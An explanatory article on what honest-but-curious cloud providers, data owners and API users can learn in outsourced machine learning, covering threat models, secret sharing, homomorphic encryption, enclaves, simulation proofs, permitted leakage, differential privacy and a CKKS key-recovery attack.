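# What honest-but-curious servers, users and institutions can learn in outsourced machine learning

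## The parties in outsourced machine learning and what each is assumed to do

Outsourced machine learning means training or running a model on computers that the owner of the data, or of the model, does not control. Examples include a hospital training a model on rented cloud machines and a clinic sending a scan to somebody else's model over the internet. Other parties then handle private information, which can include patient records, users' questions, the answers, and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold most of the model's commercial value. Researchers have built many schemes to limit what those parties can learn. Nearly all of these schemes rely on an assumption about how the parties behave. The most common assumption is that they are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the agreed procedure exactly but try to learn all they can from whatever they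 receive.

We use one example throughout. Three hospitals hold patient scans, each labelled with a diagnosis. A company uses these records to train a model that suggests a diagnosis for a new scan, and the company owns the model's weights. The company has no data centre, so a cloud provider runs both the training and the finished model. A clinic that took no part in the training sends a new patient's scan through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and gets back a suggested diagnosis.

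### Two computations and four parties

Outsourced training turns many records into one set of weights, which is itself secret. It happens rarely and takes a long time. Outsourced prediction applies the existing weights to one query and returns one answer, and it happens every time the clinic has a patient to check. In training, the hospitals supply the sensitive input. Prediction does not use their records, except through whatever trace of them the weights carry. Instead, the clinic wants to keep its scan from the company, and the company wants to keep its weights from the clinic. *Delphi* (2020), a system for private prediction, notes that without special protection, either the user hands over the sensitive input or the provider stores its proprietary network on the user's device.

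Protected training is harder than protected prediction. Sharma and Chen left prediction out of their survey, *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* (2020), because they considered it much simpler and more mature. In *SecureML* (2017), Mohassel and Zhang built the first privacy-preserving system for training neural networks on two servers. It took 21,000 seconds, or nearly six hours, to train a tiny network of 266 neurons on 60,000 examples.

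| Party | What it brings | What it should receive | What must stay hidden from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital (data owner) | Training records: scans and diagnoses | Only the access to the model that its contract grants | The other hospitals' records, the weights, the clinic's query and answer |
| The company (model owner) | The training program, later the weights | The trained weights | The training records, the query, the answer |
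| The cloud provider | Machines and staff | Payment, and openly permitted facts such as the size of the input | The training records, the query, the answer, the weights |
| The clinic (API user, and data owner of its own query) | A new patient's scan | The answer | The training records, the weights |

In real deployments, one organisation often fills several of the roles in the table. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) sorts the participants into data owners, model owners and platform owners, and notes that these can overlap. If the company ran its own servers, for example, nobody would need to hide the weights from the server operator. In a variant of training usually called federated learning, the hospitals keep their records on their own systems and send only model updates. The cloud provider is then the coordinator, which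 collects and combines the updates but should not be able to read any single hospital's update. Each hospital normally holds a working copy of the model, so the company cannot meet the table's requirement to keep the weights from the hospitals.

### Honest-but-curious, malicious and corrupted

A protocol is the agreed sequence of computations and messages. An honest party follows it and makes no further use of what it receives. An honest-but-curious party (also called semi-honest or passive) also follows the protocol, but then analyses everything it received. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, for example by supplying false data, sending malformed messages, or stopping halfway.

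Security proofs usually model a single adversary who corrupts some of the parties. The adversary learns everything a corrupted party knows and, in the malicious case, also controls what it does. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2018), stress that several corrupted parties may pool their views. A party's view consists of its own input, its random choices and every message it received, including any it has since deleted.

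The honest-but-curious model fits participants whom everyone trusts to act honestly but who cannot guarantee that nobody will break into their storage later. Evans and his co-authors give this as a realistic case, while acknowledging that an adversary that only reads can seem too weak to matter. An intruder who copies a cloud provider's memory and logs without changing anything obtains what the provider's machines received, as does an employee who browses the same logs out of curiosity. An honest-but-curious provider has exactly this knowledge, so a protocol that is safe against it is also safe against the intruder and the employee. The same book describes an organisation that splits its login keys between two hosts with different software and staff, so that a hidden intruder has to get into both.

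The honest-but-curious assumption therefore fits a well-intentioned provider with imperfect security. It no longer fits if an intruder alters the software, because the machines then stop following the protocol. If an intruder reads the machines of two separate providers, the effect is the same as if the providers had colluded, which many protocols assume does not happen.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which presents a design for private queries to cloud language models, argues that a commercial provider has an economic reason to follow the protocol, because its business depends on customers' trust and any tampering that was discovered would destroy that trust. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on tampering being discovered. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services* that a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect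 that a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model.

### What the cloud provider can read without protection

Ordinary services encrypt the connection between the clinic and the provider so that outsiders on the network can't read the scan. The provider's server then decrypts it, because the model needs the actual pixel values. From that point, in Zhou and colleagues' adversary table, the provider has a full view of prompts, outputs and the serving configuration. It cannot access only what never leaves the customer's own machines.

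For the diagnostic model, the provider can therefore read the scan, the suggested diagnosis and the company's weights, and can see who asked and when. If it also ran the training, it could read every hospital's records. Encrypted storage does not change this. Sharma and Chen mention that Google's cloud lets customers leave their keys with an outside firm, which protects stored data, but they consider protecting data during computation unsolved.

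Data can be exposed without anyone snooping on purpose. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's attempt at a more private AI service, lists some routine ways this can happen. An engineer may open a debugging session on the machine where the encrypted connection ends. Servers write error logs and performance metrics, and reliability staff often have privileged access to running systems.

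The clinic can do little about this alone. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 published defences for language-model services. Customers or application developers can deploy 20 of them on top of an unmodified API, without the provider's help, but the provider has to install every cryptographic or hardware mechanism in the set. The clinic therefore relies on the provider to run the protocol meant to keep the provider from reading the scan. This partly explains why it is so common to assume that the provider follows the protocol.

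### The tools

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000 and a hospital wants to hide a patient's age, 71. It draws a random number, say 340, gives that to one server, and gives 731 to another. Neither number reveals anything alone, but together they make 1,071, which wraps around to 71. A second patient's age, 58, might become 905 and 153. Each server can add the pieces it holds, giving 245 and 884, which combine to 129, the correct sum, though neither server has learned either age. To multiply *a* by *b*, the servers use shares, prepared in advance, of two random numbers *u* and *v* and of their product *z*. They reveal to each other only the masked differences *e* = *a* − *u* and *f* = *b* − *v*, then compute shares of the product from the identity *ab* = *ef* + *ev* + *fu* + *z*. More general schemes use *n* pieces, of which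 any *t* rebuild the secret while any *t* − 1 reveal nothing.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on ciphertexts without decrypting them. With an additive scheme, anyone who holds the encryptions of two numbers can produce an encryption of their sum, and can multiply an encrypted number by a known one through repeated addition. Richer schemes can also multiply two encrypted numbers, but the computation becomes more demanding with each successive multiplication. In 2020, Sharma and Chen considered one popular family of schemes practical for only one to three multiplications in a row. *FHEON* (2025), a software framework, runs neural networks on encrypted inputs. There are usually three keys. A public key encrypts, an evaluation key helps the server compute, and a secret key decrypts, so who can learn what depends mostly on who holds the secret key.

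Garbled circuits let two parties compute a function of both their inputs. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and assigns each wire two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate's table so that one string per input wire decrypts only one string for the output wire. The other party works through the circuit gate by gate without knowing which bit any string stands for. It obtains the strings for its input by oblivious transfer, an exchange in which the receiver picks one of two items and learns nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn which was picked. A decoding table turns the final strings into a readable result. The method can handle any function, but multiplying two *l*-bit numbers takes on the order of *l*² gates. Mohassel and Zhang therefore add and multiply on secret shares, and use small garbled circuits only for the steps of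 a neural network that are not simple arithmetic.

An enclave relies on the processor to guard a region of memory against everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Before sending any data, the remote user requests attestation, in which the processor signs a measurement of the program loaded in the enclave and the user checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Intel's SGX was the standard example when Duy and colleagues wrote, and they describe leaks that its original security model did not cover. A hostile operating system can watch which memory pages the enclave accesses, and a probe on the memory bus can record addresses even though the contents are encrypted. Researchers have used such traces to infer a protected model's predictions and, in other attacks, its architecture.

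Enclaves are attractive mainly because they are fast. In 2021, Duy and colleagues knew of no commercial accelerator chip that could be used as part of an enclave. NVIDIA has since added this feature to its GPUs, and Zhou and colleagues cite an overhead below 7% for most language-model queries. By comparison, a cryptographic protocol among three honest-but-curious parties took about five minutes to generate each token (roughly a word or piece of a word) from a model with seven billion weights. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a service on Google's cloud that combines such GPUs with Intel processors that offer similar protection.

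### The same system under different threat models

A threat model lists which parties the adversary may corrupt, how those parties may behave, and which attacks the designers exclude. Two schemes can both be described as secure against honest-but-curious parties and still give the hospitals, the company and the clinic quite different protection.

For prediction in *FHEON*, the client encrypts its input, the server computes on the ciphertext using weights it holds unencrypted, and the client decrypts the result. This protects the clinic's scan. It would also protect the company's weights if the company ran the server, but in the example the cloud provider runs it and can read them. *FHEON* says that an extension could encrypt the weights as well. *SONNI* (2025) assumes the arrangement in the example, where a model owner rents computing power from a third party, and requires that the model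 stay secret from that third party.

*MLQENABLER* (2026), a system for queries over encrypted cloud databases, treats the cloud server as the only adversary and lets every authorised client download the trained model, so the clinic could obtain the company's weights without breaking any rules. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* treats both the client and the provider as curious, and expects the client to try to work out the weights from the messages it legitimately receives. A confidential virtual machine, in effect an enclave the size of a whole virtual computer, sits between them, and the threat model treats it as a trusted extension of the client. A flaw in that hardware would expose the clinic's data even if the provider followed the protocol.

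For training, it can matter even more which parties are assumed to be corruptible. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a curious server and honest clients who never collude with it. A leader generates the keys for CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme, and gives every client the same secret key. The server gets only the public and evaluation keys. In the example, the cloud provider would combine updates that it cannot read, but if it obtained one hospital's copy of the secret key, it could decrypt the updates of all three. The hospitals must also assume that nobody can eavesdrop on their connections, since any hospital could decrypt another's upload if it intercepted it.

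Clients are assumed to be honest on the grounds that they are organisations under privacy regulation, with little incentive to behave maliciously. This seems to me too weak a justification for the scheme, because a regulated hospital may have no motive to send bad updates and still lose its key to an intruder.

In a similar setting, *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) treats the server and every participant as honest-but-curious. It also considers outsiders who can observe the protocol, and estimates privacy against whichever of these parties can learn the most about an honest client's data. An appendix covers collusion between the server and clients. A hospital can use such an analysis to see how exposed it is to the other two hospitals, a risk that a threat model excludes if it assumes all clients are honest.

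Mohassel and Zhang assume the attacker can corrupt any number of clients and at most one of the two servers. Two hospitals and one server could pool everything they have and still learn nothing about a third hospital's records beyond what the trained model reveals. The same paper describes a much faster way to prepare the random numbers for multiplication with the clients' help, but this version is secure only if the attacker corrupts either a server or some clients, but not both.

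Most designers of confidential training do not address what the trained model reveals, which is a large exception to confidentiality. Sharma and Chen found that most schemes trust whoever uses the finished model, and that some leave the model itself unprotected. Some also leave the training labels unencrypted to simplify the computation, assuming that labels reveal little more to an adversary. Sharma and Chen doubt that this assumption holds for every application, and it fails for the three hospitals, whose labels are their patients' diagnoses.

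## How a party's view sets the limit on what it learns

To prove that a protocol protects the hospitals or the clinic, cryptographers need a threat model, an exact description of what a corrupted party holds at the end of a run, and a standard for when that party has learned too much. They set this standard by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one in which a fully trusted outsider does the computing.

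### What a view contains

A party's view consists of its input, its random choices and the messages it received. It omits the messages the party sent, its intermediate results and its output because anyone who has the view can recompute them by rerunning the party's program. The view must include the random choices because a server that hides a number by adding a random mask can also remove the mask, as can an intruder who copies the server's memory.

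An honest-but-curious party has only its view to work from, so it can learn only what it can compute from that view. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans et al.) therefore considers a single attack, in which the adversary outputs its entire view. Any more sophisticated analysis could start from that output.

A party's view sets only an upper limit on what it learns, and often a very loose one. A cloud provider may hold gigabytes of ciphertext and still be unable to work out one pixel of the encrypted scan. A useful definition of what a party learns has to distinguish the data it holds from the information it can extract from that data.

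### The comparison with a trusted party

If a security definition listed everything that must stay secret, nobody would know when the list was complete. Requiring that the provider learn nothing at all about the scan is hard to make precise. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on security proofs, attributes this difficulty to what an attacker may already know about the secret, for example that an encrypted message is in English. A provider that knows its customer is a lung clinic will guess correctly that the scan shows a chest, however secure the encryption is.

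The standard solution starts from an ideal functionality, the computation that a trusted third party would perform. To train the diagnostic model, the hospitals would give their records to this party, which would train the model, give the weights to the company and give the provider nothing. For prediction, it would take the scan and the weights and return a diagnosis only to the clinic. A corrupted party in this setting would see only its own input and output.

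A real protocol is secure if a corrupted party could have made up a convincing view from its input and output alone. The algorithm that makes up the view is called the simulator, and it appears only in the proof. If the provider's view could have been made up this way, the provider learned nothing from the protocol beyond its input and output.

Formally, let *C* be the set of corrupted parties, and let party *i* have input *xᵢ* and output *yᵢ*. The definition compares two random experiments:

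- **Real:** all parties run the protocol honestly. Record the views of the parties in *C*, and the outputs of all parties.
- **Ideal:** the functionality computes all the outputs from the inputs. The simulator receives only the pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) for parties in *C* and produces fake views for them. Record the fake views, and the outputs of all parties.

The protocol is secure against honest-but-curious parties if one efficient simulator makes these two records indistinguishable for all inputs and for every set *C* that the threat model allows. "Indistinguishable" usually means computationally indistinguishable, so for any efficient test that outputs 0 or 1 when given a record, the probability of a 1 differs between the two experiments by at most a negligible amount. A negligible amount shrinks faster than 1/*p*(κ) for every polynomial *p* as the security parameter κ grows. In practice κ is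 typically 128 or 256.

To account for prior knowledge, the definition allows the test to depend on everyone's inputs, including those of the honest parties. Even someone who already has the patient's scan must be unable to tell whether the provider's view came from a real run on that scan or from a simulator that never saw it.

Honest-but-curious parties use their true inputs, so the correct output is fixed before the run begins. A simulator for a malicious party must do more, because that party can swap its input. The definition also fixes *C* in advance. Security against an intruder who watches one server and then chooses the next target requires a stronger notion, adaptive security. The simulator must then produce a server's view at the moment of the break-in and make it consistent with the messages it has already faked.

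### Why random outputs need a joint test

If the functionality is deterministic, a simpler definition is enough. The protocol must give correct outputs, except with negligible probability, and a simulator must be able to fake each corrupted party's view. The view and the outputs don't have to be tested together, because a test that has all the inputs can compute the outputs.

This argument fails for functionalities that make random choices. In Lindell's example, two parties each hold a list, and the functionality gives each party an independent random sample of the combined list. Suppose a protocol instead gives both parties the same sample. Each party then knows what the other received, which it should not. But each view looks correct on its own, because it contains one random sample of the combined list.

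Comparing all the outputs of a run with no corrupted party would expose the identical samples, but not every fault of this kind. Suppose a functionality gives a hospital a random secret key and gives the cloud provider nothing, but in the protocol the provider draws the key and sends it to the hospital. The hospital's key has exactly the right distribution. The provider's view contains only a random string, which a simulator can produce by drawing one itself. The protocol therefore passes both checks, even though the provider has the hospital's secret key.

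The joint test detects the fault because the string in the provider's view always equals the hospital's output in a real run. In the ideal experiment, the simulator has to draw its string without seeing the hospital's key, so the two match only by chance. Evans and his co-authors include all outputs in their definition but say this is not strictly necessary when at least one party is corrupted. The example of the hospital's key shows that this is wrong for random functionalities.

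### One multiplication in full

Suppose two separately managed cloud servers hold secret shares of one pixel of the clinic's scan, *x* = 7, and one of the company's weights, *w* = 5. The shares are numbers modulo 101, so arithmetic wraps around at 101. The functionality takes the servers' shares and returns fresh random shares of the product *xw*. Neither server should learn *x*, *w* or the product.

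The servers use the multiplication method described earlier. A trusted dealer has given them shares of the random numbers *a* = 20 and *b* = 33 and of their product *c*, which is 660, or 54 after wrapping around. The servers exchange their shares of the masked differences *d* = *x* − *a* = 88 and *e* = *w* − *b* = 73.

Both servers now have *d* and *e* in full, and shares of everything else. To get its share of the product, server 1 computes *de* plus *d* times its share of *b*, plus *e* times its share of *a*, plus its share of *c*. Modulo 101, this comes to 61 + 85 + 32 + 80 = 56. Server 2 does the same without the term *de* and gets 92 + 14 + 75 = 80. The two shares add up to 136, which is 35 modulo 101.

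| Value | Whole | Server 1's share | Server 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 7 | 60 | 48 |
| *w* | 5 | 22 | 84 |
| *a* | 20 | 71 | 50 |
| *b* | 33 | 9 | 24 |
| *c* | 54 | 80 | 75 |
| *d* = *x* − *a* | 88 | 90 | 99 |
| *e* = *w* − *b* | 73 | 13 | 60 |
| *xw* | 35 | 56 | 80 |

Server 1's view contains its input shares 60 and 22, the dealer's numbers 71, 9 and 80, and server 2's messages 99 and 60. Server 1 makes no random choices in this step. It computes its output share, 56, from these numbers.

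The simulator for server 1 receives the input shares 60 and 22 and the output share 56. It has no access to 7, 5 or 35. It works as follows:

1. Draw fake shares of *a* and *b* at random, say 15 and 40.
2. Draw server 2's two messages at random, say 33 and 10.
3. Compute the differences that server 1 would then obtain: *d* = 60 − 15 + 33 = 78 and *e* = 22 − 40 + 10 = −8, which is 93 modulo 101.
4. Choose the fake share of *c* so that server 1's formula gives 56. The other terms are 83 + 90 + 82, which is 53 modulo 101, so the share has to be 3.

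| Part of server 1's view | Real run | One simulated run |
|---|---|---|
| Input shares of *x* and *w* | 60, 22 | 60, 22 |
| Dealer's shares of *a*, *b* and *c* | 71, 9, 80 | 15, 40, 3 |
| Messages from server 2 | 99, 60 | 33, 10 |
| Output share that follows | 56 | 56 |

The two columns contain different numbers, as two real runs would, but only their distributions have to match. In a real run, server 2's messages are its shares of *x* and *w* minus its shares of *a* and *b*. Those shares of *a* and *b* are random, and server 1 never sees them, so each message is equally likely to be any of the 101 possible values, whatever the pixel and the weight are. If the pixel had been 8, a triple with *a* = 21 would have given the same difference, 88. The dealer's three numbers are also uniformly random and independent of the messages.

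The simulator draws four of its five numbers uniformly, and the fifth is uniform too because the functionality picked the output share at random. Because the functionality is randomized, the joint test also applies. In both experiments, server 2's output share is whatever must be added to server 1's to make 35. The real and simulated records have the same distribution, so not even an attacker with unlimited computing power could tell them apart.

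The proof covers only one corrupted server. A simulator for both servers together would receive both shares of *x*, and therefore *x* itself, so the definition offers no protection if the servers pool their views.

For most protocols that use encryption, the simulated view matches the real one only computationally. In a simple form of oblivious transfer, for example, the receiver makes one proper key pair and picks one random public key for which it has no secret key, then sends both public keys to the sender. The sender encrypts one item under each, and the receiver can decrypt only one of the two ciphertexts. The receiver's simulator gets the item that the receiver is entitled to, encrypts it under the proper key, and encrypts zero under the other key. The second ciphertext contains the wrong message, but the proof shows that anyone who could detect the difference would have broken the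 encryption scheme, so the protocol is only as secure as that scheme.

The multiplication example also shows how simulation can fail. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey of private prediction by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, warns that the parties may use each triple only once. Suppose the servers reuse *a* = 20 for a second pixel, 12. They then open 12 − 20, which is 93 modulo 101, and subtracting the earlier 88 gives 5, the exact difference between the two pixels. A simulator would have to produce two openings that differ by 5 without knowing anything about the pixels, and random guesses would succeed once in 101 attempts on average.

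A neural network needs a huge number of multiplications, so security proofs don't construct a separate simulator for each one. A proof for the whole network first assumes that an ideal functionality performs every multiplication, then replaces each call with the real protocol. This replacement is sound if the protocols are secure under composition. Evans et al. say that all the protocols in their book meet this condition when they run one after another. The intermediate products stay secret-shared throughout. If the servers opened one to save time, the simulator for the whole network would need that value too.

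### Permitted leakage

So far the simulator has received only inputs and outputs. This is almost never enough for real systems, even for plain encryption. Lindell's simulator for an encrypted message encrypts a string of zeros instead of the real message. The string must be the right length because a ciphertext usually reveals roughly how long the message is, so the definition of secure encryption gives the simulator the message length.

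Permitted leakage is information that a protocol explicitly allows a party to learn. Designers write it as a function *L* of the inputs, and the ideal functionality gives its value to the corrupted party, and so to the simulator. The proof then shows that the party learns nothing beyond its input, its output and *L*, but not that *L* is harmless. At the extreme, *L* could be every party's entire input, and a protocol that sent all the patient records unencrypted to every party would satisfy the definition.

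Security proofs often allow the model's architecture to leak. Mann and colleagues distinguish interactive schemes, in which client and server exchange messages after every layer, from non-interactive ones, in which they communicate only at the start and the end. Interactive schemes reveal the number and types of layers to the client. If the company regards its architecture as a trade secret, using such a scheme reveals that secret to the clinic, even though the security proof is correct.

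*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) is unusually explicit about what its system leaks. Two servers run a language model on a client's secret-shared input, and the proof assumes that at most one server is corrupted and that it is honest-but-curious. The model's weights are public by default, which would be unacceptable to the company in the running example. To evaluate a non-linear step on a secret number *x*, the servers reveal *x* + *r* for a fresh random mask *r*, then use special keys to look up which piece of a piecewise formula applies. The leakage function lists the number and bit-widths of the comparisons, the number of intervals in the lookup, and the length of each entry.

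A careless design could leak *x* through the size of the lookup key. Suppose numbers wrap around at 16 and the formula changes at 8, so that it has two intervals, 0–7 and 8–15. Adding a mask *r* of 3 moves the lower interval to 3–10 and splits the upper one into 11–15 and 0–2, which makes three intervals. Only the masks 0 and 8 leave two. If a server could tell from the key's size that there were two intervals, and the servers had revealed *x* + *r* = 13, then *x* could only be 13 or 5, although the mask was supposed to leave all 16 values possible. The *FuseFSS* compiler pads every lookup to a fixed number of intervals, so the sizes depend only on the public description of the step.

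The *FuseFSS* theorem also gives the simulator the revealed values *x* + *r*. This is safe because each mask is random and used once, and the proof lets the simulator sample these values itself. If masks were repeated, the revealed values would leak differences between secrets, as the reused triple does. When a theorem gives the simulator part of the transcript, a reader should look for a separate argument that this part is independent of the secrets.

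Leakage that depends on the private input is more dangerous than leakage that depends only on a public description. In an example from *SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), some systems for private language-model queries save time by dropping unimportant tokens partway through the computation. If they drop every token whose importance score falls below a fixed threshold, the number of remaining tokens varies between inputs but is always the same for a given input. Cai and colleagues call this number a "fingerprint" of the encrypted input. A provider that has the model could compute the fingerprints of many likely queries and look for a match.

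They present this as a potential risk and do not demonstrate an attack. "Fingerprint" is a little strong for one number, because a query of 128 tokens can leave at most 129 different counts, so many queries must share the same count. The counts from several layers together would narrow down the possible queries much further. A designer could add all these counts to *L* and still prove the protocol secure, since the simulator would receive them. *SecDTD* avoids the problem by always dropping half of the current tokens, so the count depends only on the length of the query. Dropping tokens early makes private inference up to 4.47 times faster, so designers are tempted to let the amount of work depend on the input.

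Timing can also reveal the same facts. The formal view records what each message contained but not when it arrived, so a standard simulation proof does not cover delays. In the systems that Cai and colleagues describe, each ciphertext packs many tokens. If 16 tokens fit into one ciphertext, a query with 17 remaining tokens needs two, and the extra work could lengthen the response time even if the protocol never disclosed the count. Designers have to make the running time independent of the secrets, or add it to *L* and justify disclosing it.

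### When the output gives away the secret

The simulator always receives the corrupted party's output, so anything that follows from the output is allowed, however sensitive it is. Suppose the clinic enters *x* = 7, the company enters *w* = 5, and the functionality gives the clinic the product, 35. The clinic can divide by 7 to get the company's weight, 5. The protocol may still be perfectly secure, because a trusted third party that returned 35 would have revealed just as much. Similarly, if two hospitals compute their total number of patients with a rare disease, each can subtract its own number to get the other's.

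Cai and colleagues do not try to hide the inference result, since revealing it is part of the ideal functionality. Mann and colleagues likewise note that API users who collect enough answers may be able to reconstruct a model or learn about its training data, whichever cryptographic method produced the answers. Designers can limit this only by changing the function itself, for example by giving less detailed answers or adding random noise.

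Differential privacy is the usual way to state how much such noise protects an individual. It bounds how much any one record can change the probability of each possible output. A randomised algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

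A small ε means the output would have been almost as likely without the person's record. The term δ allows for rare outputs that break this bound.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. The true number is 41 if Anna's record is included and 40 if it is not. Before publishing, the hospital adds a random integer *k* with probability (1/3) · 2^(−|*k*|), so it adds 0 with probability 1/3, 1 with probability 1/6, and −1 with probability 1/6. The published figure is 41 with probability 1/3 if Anna is included and 1/6 if she is not. For every possible figure, one of these two probabilities is exactly twice the other, so the release satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 2, about 0.69, and δ = 0.

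One published figure can therefore at most double an outsider's odds that Anna's record is in the count. This can raise an estimated chance of 10% to about 18%, or one of 50% to 67%. If the hospital published ten such figures with independent noise, the odds could rise by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a guarantee for one answer is little help in judging the privacy of a service that gives thousands.

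To see what δ does, suppose the hospital never adds or subtracts more than 10. Releasing the figure 51 would then prove that Anna is included, because it is impossible without her. The hospital releases 51 with a probability of about 0.0003, so the release now needs a δ of that size.

### Two definitions for two questions

The simulation definition compares a real run of a protocol with an ideal run on the same inputs, to test whether the protocol reveals more than the agreed outputs. Differential privacy compares the outputs on two data sets that differ in one record, to measure how much they reveal about that record. A protocol can meet one definition and fail the other. If two servers compute an exact count from secret shares and publish it, the protocol can meet the simulation definition, but the count is 41 with Anna's record and 40 without it, so it is not differentially private for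 any δ below 1. If the hospitals instead send all their records unencrypted to a cloud provider, which then publishes a noisy count, the count is differentially private, but the protocol fails the simulation definition because the provider sees every record.

The simulation definition can also be stricter than differential privacy, because it allows only a negligible gap between the real and the ideal experiment. Differential privacy has to let one record have more than a negligible effect on the output. Otherwise, changing all the records one after another would also have a negligible effect, and the hospital would publish practically the same thing whatever its data were. A useful answer therefore requires some loss of privacy, which ε measures.

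Differential privacy as defined here also protects only individual records. The company's weights are not a record in the training data, so a model trained with differential privacy can still be copied through its answers.

Cai and colleagues describe differential privacy as a separate technique that designers can add to a private inference system. Whether the combination protects the data depends partly on who draws the noise. Suppose the cloud provider draws it and sends it to the hospital, which adds it to the true count and publishes the result. The published figure has the right distribution, but the provider can subtract the noise and recover the exact count. One remedy is for each of two servers to add its own noise in secret-shared form, with each portion large enough to meet the target ε alone. Either server can then remove only its own portion, but the count is less accurate for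 everyone else because it contains both.

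## What one cloud server learns from ciphertexts and intermediate values

Homomorphic encryption lets the clinic use the diagnostic model through a single cloud provider. The clinic's privacy then depends on the encryption scheme and, less obviously, on who sees the answers after the clinic decrypts them, rather than on two servers not colluding. Some designs that need less computation skip the encryption and send the provider a neural network's intermediate values, which protects the input only if nobody can reconstruct it from those values.

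### Prediction on an encrypted scan

Stehlé (2024), in *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, draws the exchange as one message in each direction. For the clinic's scan it works like this:

1. The clinic generates a public key, an evaluation key and a secret key. It sends the provider everything except the secret key.
2. It writes the scan as lists of numbers, encrypts each list and uploads the ciphertexts.
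3. The provider runs the network on the ciphertexts. It adds and multiplies, uses polynomials in place of other functions, and refreshes any ciphertext whose built-in error has grown too large, a costly step called bootstrapping.
4. It returns an encrypted list of scores, one for each possible diagnosis, and the clinic decrypts it.

| Item in the provider's view | What the provider can learn from it |
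|---|---|
| Public and evaluation keys | Which queries come from the same customer |
| Ciphertexts of the scan | How many there are, and so roughly how large the scan is |
| Intermediate and final ciphertexts | Nothing more, since the provider computes them itself |
| Arrival times and network addresses | Who asks, when and how often |
| Architecture and weights, if stored unencrypted | The company's whole model |

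The number of ciphertexts reveals the size of a scan only roughly. In CKKS, the scheme for approximate numbers, one ciphertext can hold 32,768 values. A 256 × 256 pixel scan fills two ciphertexts and a 512 × 512 scan fills eight, so the provider can tell these formats apart. The clinic can prevent this by always sending eight ciphertexts.

The provider learns little else from its own computing time. It performs the same operations on every scan of a given size, because it cannot see the encrypted values and so cannot take shortcuts on easy scans. But if the clinic sends a second, more detailed scan whenever the first answer is worrying, the provider can guess the first answer from the timing of the clinic's requests.

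Encrypting the weights would protect the company, but ordinary schemes can combine two ciphertexts only if both use the same key. The company would have to encrypt its weights under the clinic's public key, and again under each other customer's key. The clinic could then decrypt the weights if it obtained the provider's encrypted copy.

### From secure encryption to a simulator

Most practical homomorphic schemes rest on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. In the simplest version, the secret key is a list **s** of *n* numbers modulo *q*. To encrypt a number *m*, the clinic draws a random list **a** and a small random error *e*, and computes

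*b* = ⟨**s**, **a**⟩ + *m* + *e* (mod *q*),

where ⟨**s**, **a**⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The ciphertext is the pair (**a**, *b*). Anyone who knows **s** can subtract ⟨**s**, **a**⟩ from *b* and get *m* + *e*.

Without the errors, anyone with *n* ciphertexts of known messages could find **s** by solving *n* linear equations in its *n* unknown entries. The LWE assumption is that, with the errors, no efficient algorithm can even distinguish the pairs (**a**, ⟨**s**, **a**⟩ + *e*) from random ones. A public key is in effect a collection of encryptions of zero, which others can combine to encrypt their own messages.

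Cryptographers state the resulting guarantee as a game. An attacker receives the public and evaluation keys, picks two messages of equal length, and gets an encryption of one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. The scheme is semantically secure, or IND-CPA secure, if no efficient attacker can guess which message was encrypted with probability more than negligibly above one half. The attacker gets the evaluation key because the provider has it too, and in CKKS that key contains an encrypted copy of the square of the secret key.

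This guarantee directly gives a simulator for the provider's view. The simulator is given the number of ciphertexts, which is permitted leakage, and the model if the provider stores it. It generates its own keys and encrypts zeros in place of the scan, as Lindell's simulator does for a single message. The provider's program can run on these ciphertexts as it does on real ones.

Replacing a scan's ciphertexts with encryptions of zeros one at a time shows why the fake view is convincing. Suppose the scan fills eight ciphertexts, and some test is 8 percentage points more likely to answer "real" on the fully real view than on the fully fake one. Then at least one of the eight replacements must lower that probability by 1 point or more. An attacker could submit that piece of the scan and a list of zeros as the two messages in the game, and use the test to win more often than the definition allows.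 The argument holds even if the test uses the scan itself, because the attacker in the game chooses both messages.

The argument assumes that the provider receives no decrypted output. Suvanto explains in *Ind-cpa-d insecurity of approximate and exact homomorphic encryption schemes* that ordinary semantic security is enough against an honest-but-curious party, but that a stronger definition is needed if the party also learns some decrypted results.

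### A linear equation in the secret key

In exact schemes, the sender spaces the possible messages far apart and the receiver rounds the error away. CKKS skips the rounding and returns *m* + *e*, the message plus the error. This makes CKKS attractive for machine learning, because measurements and model weights are already imprecise, so one more small error rarely matters, and because errors grow much more slowly during the computation than in exact schemes.

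Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that the error in the answer is enough to give away the key. A server that holds the ciphertext (**a**, *b*) and later sees its decryption can compute

*c* = *b* − Dec(**a**, *b*) = (⟨**s**, **a**⟩ + *m* + *e*) − (*m* + *e*) = ⟨**s**, **a**⟩ (mod *q*).

The message and the error both cancel, and since the server knows *c* and **a**, it is left with an exact linear equation in **s**. Usually, *n* such equations determine the whole key. The server doesn't need to know *m* in advance, and the ciphertext can come from a long computation or a fresh encryption.

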